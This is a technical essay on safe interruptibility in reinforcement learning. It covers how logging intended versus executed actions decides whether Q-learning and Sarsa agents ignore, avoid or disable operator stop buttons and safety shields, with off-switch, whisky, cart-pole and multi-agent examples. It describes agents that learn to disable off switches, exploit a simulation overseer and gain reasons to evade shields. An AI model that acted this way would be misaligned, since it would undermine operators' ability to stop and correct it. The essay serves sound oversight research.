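An engineer can change how a Q-learning robot responds to an operator without changing the learning rule. What matters is which action the training log credits with the result of an overridden step. Suppose the robot in the loading bay chooses "forward" and the operator stops it, so it stays in the bay and earns nothing. The log can describe this step in two ways:

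| Action recorded | Log entry (state, action, reward, next state) | Value that the update changes |
|---|---|---|
| Executed | bay, stop, 0, bay | "stop" in the bay |
| Intended | bay, forward, 0, bay | "forward" in the bay |

The proofs that Q-learning ignores interruptions assume that the log records the executed action. If it records the intended action instead, and the operator stops the robot 90% of the time, the same algorithm learns from data in which nine in ten "forward" actions leave the robot where it was. The estimated value of going across falls from 0.9 to 0.47, its actual return, so the robot takes the way round, or breaks the stop-signal receiver if that would earn more reward.

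Developers can easily make this choice by accident. A training program has a record of the action the policy sent, but it receives the action that took effect only if something reports it. If the stop button sits between the program and the wheels, the program will probably record the intended action. Leike and colleagues encountered this problem in their off-switch experiment, where the interruption replaced the agent's "left" with "up". They had to change their implementation slightly so that Rainbow updated the value of "up", and they note that this mattered for their finding that Rainbow ignores interruptions.

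### How the override becomes part of the environment

Let m(b | s, a) be the probability that action b takes effect when the agent intends a in state s. The override first turns a into b, and the environment then draws the next state from P_S(s′ | s, b). A learner that records only a sees the combined result of both steps. To get its probabilities, one averages over the actions that may replace a:

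P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b m(b | s, a) P_S(s′ | s, b)

R′(s, a) = Σ_b m(b | s, a) R(s, b)

Here Σ_b means the sum over all actions b. If m doesn't change during training, P′ and R′ don't either, so they define an ordinary MDP in which nothing overrides the agent. Q-learning finds the optimal policy for that MDP. Any policy earns the same rewards with the same probabilities there as in the original task with the override, so Q-learning finds the policy that maximises the reward actually obtained.

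Q-learning with intended actions responds more strongly to overrides than Empirical Sarsa does, because it also accounts for overrides on the current step. In the aisle with the speed governor, it values "fast" at 0.2 and "slow" at 1, so the robot enters and drives slowly. The robot earns 0.9, compared with 0.5 under Empirical Sarsa.

In Langlois and Everitt's small whisky grid, random moves that lean down and left replace 90% of the agent's choices after it drinks. An agent that intends to go right, for example, goes down with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The table gives m for every intended move:

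| Intended move | Right | Left | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 19% | 36% | 9% | 36% |
| Left | 9% | 46% | 9% | 36% |
| Up | 9% | 36% | 19% | 36% |
| Down | 9% | 36% | 9% | 46% |

The agent's choice shifts these probabilities by only ten percentage points. The grid has two rows of four cells. If the gold is in the top right corner and the agent drinks two cells to the left of it, reaching the gold takes about 90 steps on average even with the best choices. Each step reduces the total reward by 1, so the agent loses far more than the 5 it gains by drinking. An agent that records executed actions estimates that it will need only two steps, so it drinks. Langlois and Everitt predict that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa would avoid the whisky if they recorded intended actions.

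### Overrides that depend on more than the chosen action

The derivation assumes that m(b | s, a) stays fixed when the policy changes. This is true of a filter that turns every forbidden "forward" into "stop", but not of one that removes the forbidden action and rescales the rest of the policy. Under the second filter, if the policy makes left three times as likely as right, a blocked "forward" becomes "left" three times in four. If the policy later makes left and right equally likely, a blocked "forward" becomes "left" only half the time. The average result of intending "forward" therefore changes with the policy.

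Langlois and Everitt's condition for recasting an override is that the override depends only on the state and π(s), the policy's choice in that state. If the policy always picks a single action, π(s) is that action, but if the policy is random, π(s) is a list of probabilities, which a table with one value per action cannot represent. In the inverting bandit, for example, the chance of getting each arm depends on the policy's probabilities, not on which arm the agent drew. An engineer could still recast the bandit by treating the list of probabilities as the action, but the learner would then have infinitely many actions to compare.

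Nothing similar works for Simulation-Oversight, where the override in Real depends on what the policy does in Sim. If Q-learning recorded intended actions there, the agent would still learn to exploit in Sim, and would do so on 93% of visits because it sometimes explores. In Real, an intended exploit would then earn 3 on 7% of visits and −3 on the rest, an average of −2.6. The agent would therefore choose Sim and exploit there, missing the evolution strategy's better policy for the same reason Empirical Sarsa does.

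### The off switch and the whisky

The two best-known experiments on modified actions used executed actions. In Leike and colleagues' off-switch grid, an episode lasts at most 100 steps and each step gives a reward of −1, so an agent held on the interruption tile until the end receives −100. A second score, hidden from the agent, excluded interrupted episodes. On that score, pressing the button only lengthens the path, which lowers the score by about 4 points.

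In the original whisky gridworld, drinking the whisky raised the agent's own exploration rate from 0.2 to 0.9, so most of its moves became random. Q-learning credits the result of an exploratory move to that move, since otherwise it would learn nothing from exploring. The original experiment therefore had no separate intended action to record. Langlois and Everitt's version has one, because it introduces the random moves after the agent has chosen an action.

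| Learner | Year | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, with Q-learning's update | 2017 | Left it alone | Drank |
| Rainbow, with Sarsa's update | 2017 | Not reported | Avoided |
| A2C | 2017 | Disabled it | Not run |
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | 2021 | Left it alone | Drank |
| Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategy | 2021 | Disabled it | Avoided |

In 2017, Leike and colleagues trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was often unstable. Their results therefore show what each method learns when training goes reasonably well, but give little evidence of how often it fails.

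Langlois and Everitt also changed the off-switch grid for their 2021 experiments. In the original, whether an agent on the interruption tile could move depended on whether it had already been interrupted, so the override depended on the past. They added a cell below the tile. An interruption moves the agent into this cell, which it can never leave. The override then depends only on the agent's position, as the modified-action MDP requires.

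Their paper is inconsistent about how much training this involved. The captions give 15 runs and 100 million steps, but the appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million steps. According to the appendix, each learner's final policies all agreed, but according to a caption, individual Virtual Sarsa runs in the off-switch grid fluctuated between strategies. A fixed learning rate probably caused this, according to the paper. The difference between the learners matches the proofs, so these discrepancies cast little doubt on it. But the evidence that Virtual Sarsa reliably leaves the switch alone is weaker than the summary table suggests.

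### Ignoring the operator while avoiding damage

None of these learners did what the designers wanted in both grids. Langlois and Everitt point out that a single algorithm can do so if the designer can choose whether to treat each intervention as an action modification or as a state transition. Q-learning would leave the off switch alone if it recorded executed actions there, and would avoid the whisky if it recorded intended actions after drinking.

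A real robot may face both kinds of intervention at once. Suppose the delivery robot has an operator it should ignore and a worn motor it should plan around. Its command passes through the stop button and then goes to the motor, which sometimes turns "forward" into "left". The engineer can record the command at the point between the two:

- If the operator presses the button, the log records "stop", and the value of "forward" doesn't change.
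- If the motor slips, the log still records "forward", so the slip lowers the value of "forward".

Q-learning then solves a task with a faulty motor and no operator. From the same log, the robot would also learn to avoid a pothole that damages its wheels, if its state includes the damage. However, it can learn this only from steps taken when its wheels were already damaged. An agent in a grid can drink the whisky thousands of times, but an engineer would want a physical robot to get most of its experience with damaged wheels in simulation.

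Recording the operator's stops as executed actions also assumes that the operator knows nothing relevant that is missing from the robot's state. Suppose the operator stops the robot only when a forklift is coming, which the robot cannot see. The log would then contain "forward" only for moments when the bay was clear, and the robot would learn that going forward never causes a collision. This would be harmless while the operator stayed on duty, but dangerous for a self-driving car whose supervisor left after training. The modified-action MDP excludes this case by assuming that the override depends only on the policy and the state.

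### What safety shields record

A shield is a safety filter that either replaces an unsafe action or projects it, which means executing the safe action closest to it. Researchers disagree about whether the learner should then record the intended action or the executed one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists earlier replacement and projection methods. Of the 13 for which it specifies the recorded action, 11 record the intended action and two record the executed one.

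Recent work is still divided on which action to record. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the system executes a fallback but stores the agent's proposed action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead recommends training the critic, the part of the learner that estimates values, on the executed action. According to *RECREG* (2026), which trains a backup policy to take over from the agent, the earlier method Recovery RL treats the proposed action as the executed one, so that interventions become part of the environment.

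*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested the options by training five algorithms to keep a simulated quadrotor stable, with ten random seeds each. Recording the executed action helped when the shield projected unsafe actions, but hurt when it replaced them with random safe ones. The paper's explanation is that a replacement usually differs more from the agent's choice than a projection does, so the agent's policy is less likely to have produced it. The harm was most noticeable with PPO, an on-policy method, which assumes that its data come from the current policy. The paper therefore recommends recording executed actions only with off-policy methods. Across all five algorithms, the best results came from recording the intended action and adding a penalty for each correction. This evidence comes from simple balancing tasks, where staying safe and doing well largely coincide.

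Even when the executed action is recorded, whether a shielded agent is indifferent depends on whether the next action in the update passes through the shield. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores both actions and trains its critic on the executed one. For the next action, it samples from the agent's policy and runs the sample through the filter before looking up its value. The critic therefore learns the policy's value with the filter always in place, as in the empirical policy value objective. To leave the filter out, an engineer would use the unfiltered sample as the next action.

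Recording executed actions causes a problem when the shield never fails. Suppose a shield turns "forward" into "stop" every time the robot is in the loading bay. The log then contains no example of "forward" there, so the value of "forward" never changes from its initial setting. If that value is 0, the robot goes round the bay. If it is 2, going across appears to be worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the robot drives into the bay and waits there for ever. The convergence proofs don't rule out this dependence on an arbitrary setting, because they require every action to keep appearing in the data for every state. A neural network would estimate the missing value from similar states, but its estimate may be no better.

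Masking avoids part of this difficulty by letting the agent choose only from safe actions, so the intended and executed actions are always the same. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained with a mask in a grid with lava reached high rewards early and rarely fell in. An unshielded agent also did reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training. A designer using Q-learning with a mask still has to decide which actions to include in the maximum over next actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes only the allowed ones. If the maximum covered every action, the agent's value estimates would assume that it could take actions the mask forbids.

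### When different proposals have the same result

Recording the intended action has a drawback too, because the agent may never find the best action when the shield projects unsafe ones. Suppose a shield limits a robot to 1 metre per second, and the best speed is 0.8. If the robot proposes 1.5 or 3, it drives at 1 either way and earns the same reward. A critic trained on intended speeds will learn that every speed above 1 is equally good. A robot that starts by proposing 3 earns no more by proposing slightly less, so it may never find 0.8. In that case, it will drive at 3 if someone later removes the shield.

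Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and compare two ways of training with such a shield. The first treats the shield as part of the environment, so the critic learns values for intended actions. The second treats it as the last layer of the policy, so the critic learns values for executed actions and the training signal passes back through the shield to the policy. They prove that both have the same optimal values under mild assumptions. Both take the shield into account, but only the first records the intended action.

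Aliasing affects both approaches. In the speed example, a small change to a proposed speed of 3 does not change the executed speed, so the signal passed back through the shield is zero. A critic trained on intended speeds should also give nearby proposals the same value, but small errors in its estimates can still move the policy. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm when the shield is part of the policy.

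Their experiments supported this. They trained TD3, an off-policy method that chooses one definite action in each state, to balance a pendulum and a quadrotor, steer around obstacles and manage a building's energy use. Treating the shield as part of the environment clearly worked better in every task except the pendulum, where the results were similar. Several runs with the shield inside the policy never converged. Adding training terms that discourage unsafe proposals fixed this and made the approach work at least as well as the other approach, but the added terms increased computing time to 3 to 12 times as much. With A2C, which learns values for states rather than actions, the two approaches gave identical results.

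For a permanent shield, an engineer can therefore reasonably start by recording the intended action on performance grounds, which requires no change to the learning algorithm. But the resulting agent has a reason to avoid or disable the shield whenever that would earn more reward, so it must not be able to do either.

### Learned models of the world

Some agents plan with a learned model that predicts the next state and reward. The engineer who trains the model faces the same choice of which action to record. If the data pair each result with the executed action, the model will predict that "forward" in the bay delivers the parcel, and a planner using it will cross the bay. If the data pair each result with the intended action, the model will predict that "forward" works one time in ten, and the same planner will go round.

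A model can also include the shield as a separate part. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on Dyna-Q, which adds practice on simulated steps to ordinary Q-learning. Its shield intervenes if the agent's action would lead to an unsafe situation within the next several steps. The shield then simulates a game in which the agent tries to earn reward while the shield opposes it, and executes the action that does best in the game. The planning therefore accounts for later interventions as well as the immediate one. This requires a model that predicts the results of executed actions. If the model had learned from intended actions, its predictions would already include the shield's corrections, and the game would count them twice.

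The consequences are more serious when the shield depends on a learned model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that continually updates its model of the environment with new data from the agent. Suppose such a shield learned from intended actions. Each time the robot tried to drive off the edge of the loading dock, the shield would stop it, and the log would record "forward" followed by no fall. The model's estimate of the risk of driving forward at the edge would gradually decrease, and the shield would eventually allow the robot to do it. A shield's model must therefore learn from executed actions, even if the agent it protects learns from intended ones.

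The simplest way to meet both needs is to store the intended and the executed action at every step. From the executed actions, an engineer can estimate P_S, which describes how the environment responds. From the pairs of intended and executed actions, the engineer can estimate m, which describes how the operator or shield intervenes. A planner ignores the interventions if it uses only P_S and takes them into account if it also uses m. The engineer can compute both plans before running either, and check whether the plan that anticipates the operator involves the stop-signal receiver.

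## Checking that learning reaches the predicted policy

A Q-learning robot whose log records executed actions has an objective that does not include the operator. But the objective only describes where learning should end. The robot may reach that point too slowly to matter, or never try the actions it would need to learn about. An engineer therefore has to check whether the algorithm converges to the predicted solution and whether a real training run has come close to it.

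### A convergence theorem for modified actions

Theorem 5 of Langlois and Everitt covers learners that keep a table of values and use Sarsa's update, with some rule Λ choosing the next action a′ from the next state and the current table. In Q-learning, Λ picks the action with the highest value. In Virtual Sarsa it samples from the agent's policy, and in Empirical Sarsa it uses whatever action the environment executes. The theorem gives three conditions under which the table converges, with probability 1, to values that satisfy the corresponding objective:

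- Λ may change during training, for instance as exploration fades, but it must settle down.
- For each state and action, the learning rates must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.
- The objective must have a solution.

A learning rate of 1/N, where N counts the updates to an entry, meets the second condition. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so an entry can recover from any starting value. The sum of the squares is finite (about 1.64), so random noise can average out.

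The proof is a contraction argument, meaning that each round of updates shrinks the largest error. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the worst entry in the table is wrong by 10. The target of each update is an actual reward plus 0.9 times another entry, so on average it is wrong by at most 9. Once the updates have brought every entry to within 9 of its correct value, the targets are wrong on average by at most 8.1. After 22 rounds, the largest error is below 1. Exploration adds error too, but this disappears as exploration fades.

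Q-learning converges to the optimal values of the unmodified MDP if every action takes effect infinitely often in every state (Theorem 6). Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if it meets the same condition and its policy approaches the greedy one (Theorem 7).

Theorem 8 makes a similar claim for Empirical Sarsa, but it needs a restriction that it doesn't state. The proof compares the current table with the solution as if the same rule chose the next action for both. This works for greedy choices, because the maxima of two tables differ by no more than the largest difference between corresponding entries. It also works if an operator overrides greedy choices with a fixed probability. But it can fail if the override depends on the policy, because the current table and the solution can then lead to different overrides.

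The loading bay is a counterexample. Suppose the operator expects any robot whose policy is to cross the bay, and so never stops it. If a robot's policy is to go round, the operator stops it on 90% of the steps it begins in the bay.

| Robot's policy | Value of going across | Value of going round | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across | 0.90 | 0.81 | Across |
| Round | 0.47 | 0.81 | Round |

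Both policies are greedy for their own values, so the empirical objective has two solutions, contrary to the claim in Theorem 5 that there can be only one. Early experience may determine which one Empirical Sarsa reaches. So if an override depends on the policy, an engineer should train Empirical Sarsa several times from different starting values. Theorems 6 and 7 do not have this problem.

Even a learner that meets all the conditions can be extremely slow. Langlois and Everitt used a learning rate of 1/N in two of their environments, but in the off-switch grid, learning how bad a permanent interruption is took far too long at that rate. If a cell holds the agent forever at a reward of −1 per step, with γ = 0.99, its true value is −100. With a learning rate of 1/N and a starting value of 0, the estimate is only about −13 after a million updates, and it takes roughly 10^30 updates to reach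 −50.

They therefore used a fixed learning rate of 0.1, which reaches −50 in about 700 updates. But the squares of a fixed rate sum to infinity, so the noise never averages out. This fits the fluctuations they saw in individual Virtual Sarsa runs.

### Keeping every action in the data

The most easily violated condition is that every action must take effect infinitely often in every state. An ε-greedy agent can ensure this by exploring in an ordinary MDP, but not in a modified-action MDP, where the override may replace its exploratory actions too. Langlois and Everitt note that no general exploration rule solves this problem.

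Their own off-switch grid breaks the condition, because only the forced action ever takes effect in the cell that holds the interrupted agent. This doesn't affect the choice that matters, because the agent's move towards the goal still takes effect half the time on the interruption tile.

Simulation-Oversight shows how fading exploration can make the problem worse. Once Q-learning has learned to exploit the flaw in simulation, the supervisor lets the real agent act only when the simulated agent explores and picks an action other than the exploit. This happens with probability 2ε/3, since two of the three actions are not exploits. The real agent must then also explore to complete the task honestly, which happens with probability ε/3. Honest completion therefore takes effect on 2ε²/9 of visits, or about one in 450 when ε is 0.1.

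Suppose ε falls as 1/n, where n is the number of visits. In an ordinary MDP this is slow enough, because the chances of trying an action add up to infinity. Here they add up to only 0.37, so the agent may never complete the real task honestly, however long training lasts.

Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that avoid this for interruptions (Proposition 11). As before, θ is the probability that the agent obeys a button press, and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1.

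| Exploration rate ε | Probability of obeying θ | What n or t counts |
|---|---|---|
| c/√n | 1 − c′/√n | Visits to the current state |
| c/log t | 1 − c′/log t | All steps so far |

The square roots follow from the exploration condition. To try a particular one of m actions, the agent must explore, pick that action and ignore the button. The chance of all three is at least

(1/m) × ε × (1 − θ) = c c′ / (m n)

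and these chances add up to infinity. If ε and 1 − θ both fell as 1/n, their product would fall as 1/n² and the sum would be finite.

The same proof works for other ways of dividing 1/n between the two factors. For example, ε could fall as n^(−0.1) and 1 − θ as n^(−0.9). After 10,000 visits, the button would then fail once in 4,000 presses instead of once in 100, but the agent would still explore on 40% of visits instead of 1%. So θ can rise faster if the engineer accepts exploration that fades more slowly, which partly answers an open question from Orseau and Armstrong. But if the operator always blocks some action, the guarantee still requires the expected number of failed presses to add up to infinity, so no schedule can keep the guarantee and make the button perfectly reliable after a finite time.

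### What 10,000 visits guarantee

Take the square-root schedule with both constants equal to 1 and four actions. On visit 10,000, the agent explores with probability 0.01, picks a given action with probability 0.25 if it does, and ignores the button with probability 0.01. The guaranteed chance of trying that action is

0.01 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.000025

or one in 40,000. Over all 10,000 visits, the expected number of tries is about 2.4, and half of these come in the first 75 visits. There is an 8% chance that the agent never tries the action at all. To expect ten tries, one would have to wait for about 10^17 visits.

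These figures describe the worst case, in which the operator presses the button on every visit, the interruption never uses the action, and the agent currently prefers another one. Its preferred action takes effect about 190 times in the same period. If the operator presses on half of the visits, each of the other actions gets about 26 tries. The shortage is therefore most severe in states where the operator nearly always intervenes.

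The logarithmic schedule gives each action a chance of about 0.003 at step 10,000 if the agent is in the right state, but 11% of presses still fail.

A couple of early tries can easily mislead the robot. When it first moves forward in the bay, it may not yet know that a delivery point lies beyond, so "forward" gets a low value. It then needs more tries to correct this value, and the schedule may not provide them in any realistic training time. If the robot still goes round the bay after a million steps, this is consistent with Theorem 6, which puts no limit on how long learning takes, but a robot that had learned to avoid the operator would behave the same way.

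An engineer can tell these cases apart by counting how often each action took effect in each state. If "forward" took effect in the bay only twice, the robot's detour is weak evidence about its objective.

### An agent that can learn any computable environment

Q-learning needs states that recur, and a real environment may never return to exactly the same state. Orseau and Armstrong's Theorem 18 is therefore about an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer program could simulate. Nobody could build this agent, because it is uncomputable, but the theorem shows that safe interruptibility doesn't depend on a small environment with recurring states.

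The agent is adapted from a 2011 design by Lattimore and Hutter. It has a list of all such environments, assumes that the first one consistent with its experience is correct, and follows the best policy for that environment. Occasionally it acts at random for log t steps in a row. If this reveals that its assumption is wrong, it moves down the list to the next environment consistent with its experience. It never moves past the true environment, because no experience contradicts it, so it changes its assumption only finitely many times.

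Interruptions can interfere with these experiments. Suppose a specific sequence of ten actions would reveal a mistake, the agent has four actions to choose from, and the operator presses the button at every step. After a million steps, a burst of random actions has about a 4 in 10^18 chance of producing that sequence without interruption. The proof requires only that such chances sum to infinity over all future time, which they do.

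Orseau and Armstrong had to change how often the bursts start. In the original design, a burst starts at time t with probability 1/t, which would let θ rise only as 1 − 1/log log t, so 38% of button presses would still fail after a million steps. They instead start bursts with probability about 1/(2√t), which allows θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1) and reduces the failures at the same point to 7%.

The agent meets only the weak form of safe interruptibility, in which the average shortfall over time goes to zero. In a million steps it starts about 1,000 bursts of exploration of at most 14 steps each, so it explores on no more than 1.4% of steps. This share keeps shrinking, but the bursts never stop, and they get longer. During each burst the agent can fall well short of the best policy. A warehouse robot of this kind might work perfectly for weeks and then drive around at random for a dozen steps. The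 theorem also does not cover environments with any randomness, such as a warehouse where rain is unpredictable.

### The cart-pole experiments

In 2016 and 2017, Richard Möhn tested how interruptions affect real learners in cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The learner earns reward for every step the pole stays up. In one version of the task, Möhn interrupted the learner whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right of the centre. He used Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa in which each reward also updates the values of earlier steps.

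In a write-up he later labelled *Outdated*, Möhn reported that both learners responded to interruptions. Sarsa(λ) spent four to six times as many steps on the left with interruptions as without, and Q-learning spent two to three times as many. But the results changed when he repeated the experiment. The table gives the base-2 logarithm of the time on the right divided by the time on the left, so −1 means twice as long on the left as on the right.

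| Run | Sarsa(λ), uninterrupted | Sarsa(λ), interrupted | Q-learning, uninterrupted | Q-learning, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.75 | −2.86 | 0.19 | −1.58 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −2.05 | −0.17 | −1.14 |
| 3 | 0.78 | −1.82 | 0.08 | −0.10 |
| 4 | −1.25 | 0.26 | −1.07 | 0.70 |
| 5 | −1.37 | 0.29 | 0.68 | −0.71 |

Interruptions moved Sarsa(λ) to the left in three runs and to the right in two. The average change was −0.4 for Sarsa(λ) and −0.5 for Q-learning, but the standard deviations between runs were 2.1 and 1.4, which is too much variation for five runs to establish an effect.

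Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, also found a flaw in the way Möhn counted steps. Möhn, writing as rmoehn on the forum LessWrong, explained that an uninterrupted cart could cross the line at 1 and come back, and its later steps would still count. An interrupted cart's count ended when it crossed. For example, two carts with identical policies might each spend 100 steps on the left and 100 on the right before crossing. If the uninterrupted cart then returns and spends another 50 steps on the right, the interrupted one appears to prefer the left by comparison. Patrick LaVictoire suggested ending the count at the first crossing in both cases.

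Möhn, in *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, used this fix and ten times as much data. He also broke ties between actions at random, because always choosing the same action had made the cart's movements lopsided. The interrupted carts were still slightly further left on average:

| Learner | Mean position, uninterrupted | Mean position, interrupted |
|---|---|---|
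| Sarsa(λ) | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Q-learning | −0.07 | −0.16 |

These shifts are less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the cart's position. Möhn drew no conclusion from them. The distribution of positions took a long time to stabilise, and for Q-learning it started changing again after six million steps.

Even a clear effect would not have contradicted the theorems, because the interruptions in this task ended the episode instead of replacing the cart's action. When the learner crossed the line, it lost all the reward it could still have earned, just as it did when it dropped the pole. Q-learning should therefore learn to avoid the line. A test of Theorem 6 would need interruptions that override the cart's push and let the episode continue, and a learner that records the executed push. Möhn listed a change to Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme among his ideas for further work.

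### How to measure indifference

The cart-pole results suggest measuring what the agent chooses instead of where it spends its time. Where it spends its time depends on the executed actions, so interruptions can change this even if the policy stays the same. Langlois and Everitt switched exploration off after training and checked whether, at the first point where the agent had a choice, it was more likely to move towards the button or away from it. Only one path led to that point, so every agent faced the same decision.

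The reward can also be misleading. In the off-switch grid, *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) lists a direct path of 8 steps that earns 42 if the agent is not interrupted, and a 12-step detour to the button that earns 38. With interrupted episodes included at −100 each, the direct path averages −29, which is 67 less than the detour, but the two paths differ by only 4 points on the hidden safety score of Leike and colleagues. Leike and colleagues warn that this score can also fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted. Counting how often the agent presses the button is simpler.

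The interruptions must happen during training. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent trained without them earned a reward of 9,967. When a person then started interrupting it with a button, its reward fell to 5,655, but it never disabled the button. The agent had never had a chance to learn that the button reduced its reward, so its behavior isn't evidence that it was indifferent.

An engineer should also choose an interruption rate at which a reward maximiser would behave differently from an agent that ignores interruptions. In the loading bay, stopping the robot on 30% of steps would not distinguish the two, but stopping it on 90% would. Training a learner that should respond to interruptions, such as Empirical Sarsa, in the same task shows whether the test can detect a response.

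Each training run should count as one observation, however many steps it contains, because all the steps in a run depend on what that run learned. If the policies from two uninterrupted runs differ as much as those from an interrupted and an uninterrupted run, the test has not shown that interruption changes the learned policy.

The definition of safe interruptibility covers every pattern of interruptions, and even a good test includes only some of them. Joel Lehman suggested to Möhn that a second learner could control the interruptions and earn reward for making the first learner behave badly. This would find harmful patterns that an engineer might not think of.

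Simulated operators may also be unrealistic. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real human interventions and found that the quality of the agent's latest action barely predicted them. People took over when the agent had stopped making progress or was regressing. Q-learning can in principle ignore such interruptions too, because they change which actions take effect but not what those actions lead to. However, an operator who waits for the agent to get stuck will produce different data from one who interrupts at random, and may leave some actions almost untried. A test should therefore include both kinds of operator.

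### Neural networks in place of tables

Theorems 5 to 8 assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action. A neural network calculates all the values from shared weights, so an update for one state also changes the values of others. Such an update may reduce the error in common situations while increasing it in rare ones, in which case the contraction argument fails. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a network learns to ignore interruptions.

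The most direct evidence is still from 2017, when Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow did not tamper with the off switch. Their network was small, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and the exploration rate fell from 100% to 1% over the first 900,000 of a million steps. The task also favoured Q-learning, because the interruption came only half the time and the network therefore saw many examples of the agent continuing to the goal.

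A more persistent operator would make the task harder because some actions would rarely take effect. Rainbow learned from a store of its latest 10,000 transitions. If all of these began in the same state and an action had a 0.000025 probability of taking effect there, the store would contain 0.25 examples of that action on average, so usually none. A table would keep its last estimate for the action, but a network's estimate could change whenever the network was updated for other actions. An engineer could reduce this risk by keeping rare executed actions in a separate store and training on them regularly.

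*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead fills the gap with a penalty. It trains a deep Q-learning agent to play a snake game behind a shield that blocks unsafe moves. An "informed" shield also gives the agent a negative reward for each blocked move, so that the network learns something about moves the agent can never make. But the penalty makes the shield part of what the agent learns, so this method isn't suitable if the agent should ignore the shield.

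Exploration can also hide what a network has learned. In another of Leike and colleagues' environments, an opponent put the reward in whichever of two boxes the agent was less likely to choose. Rainbow learned to walk into a wall until a random exploratory move took it to one of the boxes. This worked reasonably well until exploration had almost stopped. Tests for indifference should use the final policy, because a policy that depends on random moves may behave very differently without them.

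The same experiments give a reason not to rely on a single layout. After training the agents to walk round a lake of lava, Leike and colleagues moved the bridge over it by one cell. The Rainbow agent's average return in the new layout was −72.5. The agents sometimes ran straight at the lava, or bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. If a network leaves the off switch alone in one layout, an engineer should move the switch and test the network again.

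## When interruptions reach the agent through what it observes

The proofs for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa assume a single agent that can see everything relevant in its current state. Under those assumptions, leaving the override out of the update is enough to make the agent ignore it. It may not be enough if other learners share the environment, because their behaviour changes when someone interrupts them. It may also not be enough if the agent relies on a memory that keeps updating while someone else is in control.

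*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car earns reward for making good time and loses a little for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate. When it snows and Adam needs to brake, he is afraid to because Bob's car is too close.

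Nobody ever overrides Bob's car, so its intended and executed actions always match, and it makes no difference which the log records. Bob's car observes Adam's braking as part of how traffic behaves, and Q-learning adapts to that behavior. If Adam were malicious, he could brake on purpose to teach Bob's car bad habits.

### A definition for several learners

The 2016 definition of safe interruptibility compares the learned policy with the best one. When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and learning may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore ask only that interruptions leave each individual update unchanged. They call this dynamic safe interruptibility, and it requires two things for every pattern of interruptions:

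- **Exploration.** Some sequence θ_t approaches 1 while every combination of the agents' actions still takes effect infinitely often in every state.
- **Independence.** For every agent i and every possible table q,

P(Q⁽ⁱ⁾_{t+1} = q | Q_t, s_t, a_t, θ) = P(Q⁽ⁱ⁾_{t+1} = q | Q_t, s_t, a_t)

Q_t stands for all the agents' value tables at time t, and a_t for the action that agent i records. If two training runs have reached the same tables, state and recorded action, each possible next table must have the same probability in both, even if the agents obey their stop buttons more often in one run.

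This definition does not require the agents to learn anything useful. An agent that explores but never changes its table satisfies both conditions. In the reviews that the NIPS (2017) conference published with the paper, a reviewer asked whether either definition implies the other. This example shows that the new definition does not imply the old one, which partly answers the question. Interruptions can still influence the outcome by making some updates more frequent than others. If the agents could settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, this may determine which one they reach.

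The exploration schedule in the paper needs a correction. For m agents, El Mhamdi and colleagues let both the exploration rate ε and the chance 1 − θ of ignoring the button fall as n^(−1/m), where n counts visits to the state. In the worst case, all m agents have to explore and ignore their buttons on the same step. The chance of this is proportional to

(ε (1 − θ))^m = (n^(−2/m))^m = 1/n²

These chances add up to a finite number, so the agents may try some combinations only a few times. With one agent, the schedule would also conflict with the square roots that Orseau and Armstrong needed. Using n^(−1/(2m)) instead makes the chances shrink like 1/n, which is slow enough that their sum is no longer finite. For two agents this means using fourth roots, so after 10,000 visits each agent would still ignore up to one press in ten. The paper's other schedule, which uses logarithms, doesn't have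 this problem.

### A matching game with two buttons

The paper's smallest example has two agents, a and b, and no states. Each picks 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Each agent has an interruption button, which makes a play 0 and b play 1. Someone presses both buttons on every step, and each agent obeys with probability θ.

Suppose both agents use Q-learning, each sees only its own action, and b currently prefers 1. If a plays 0, it gets the reward only if b ignores its button, explores and happens to pick 0. The probability is

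(1 − θ) × ε × ½

With ε = 0.1, this is 5% when θ is 0 and 0.5% when θ is 0.9. The average update for a's action 0 therefore depends on how often b obeys its button, which breaks the independence condition. Q-learning's update rule hasn't changed, but agent a has no information that distinguishes a change in b's behaviour from a change in the reward.

The damage is easier to see if b prefers 0. Agent a should then play 0 as well:

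| θ | a's value for 0 | a's value for 1 | Values of 0 and 1 without interrupted steps | Value of both playing 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1 |
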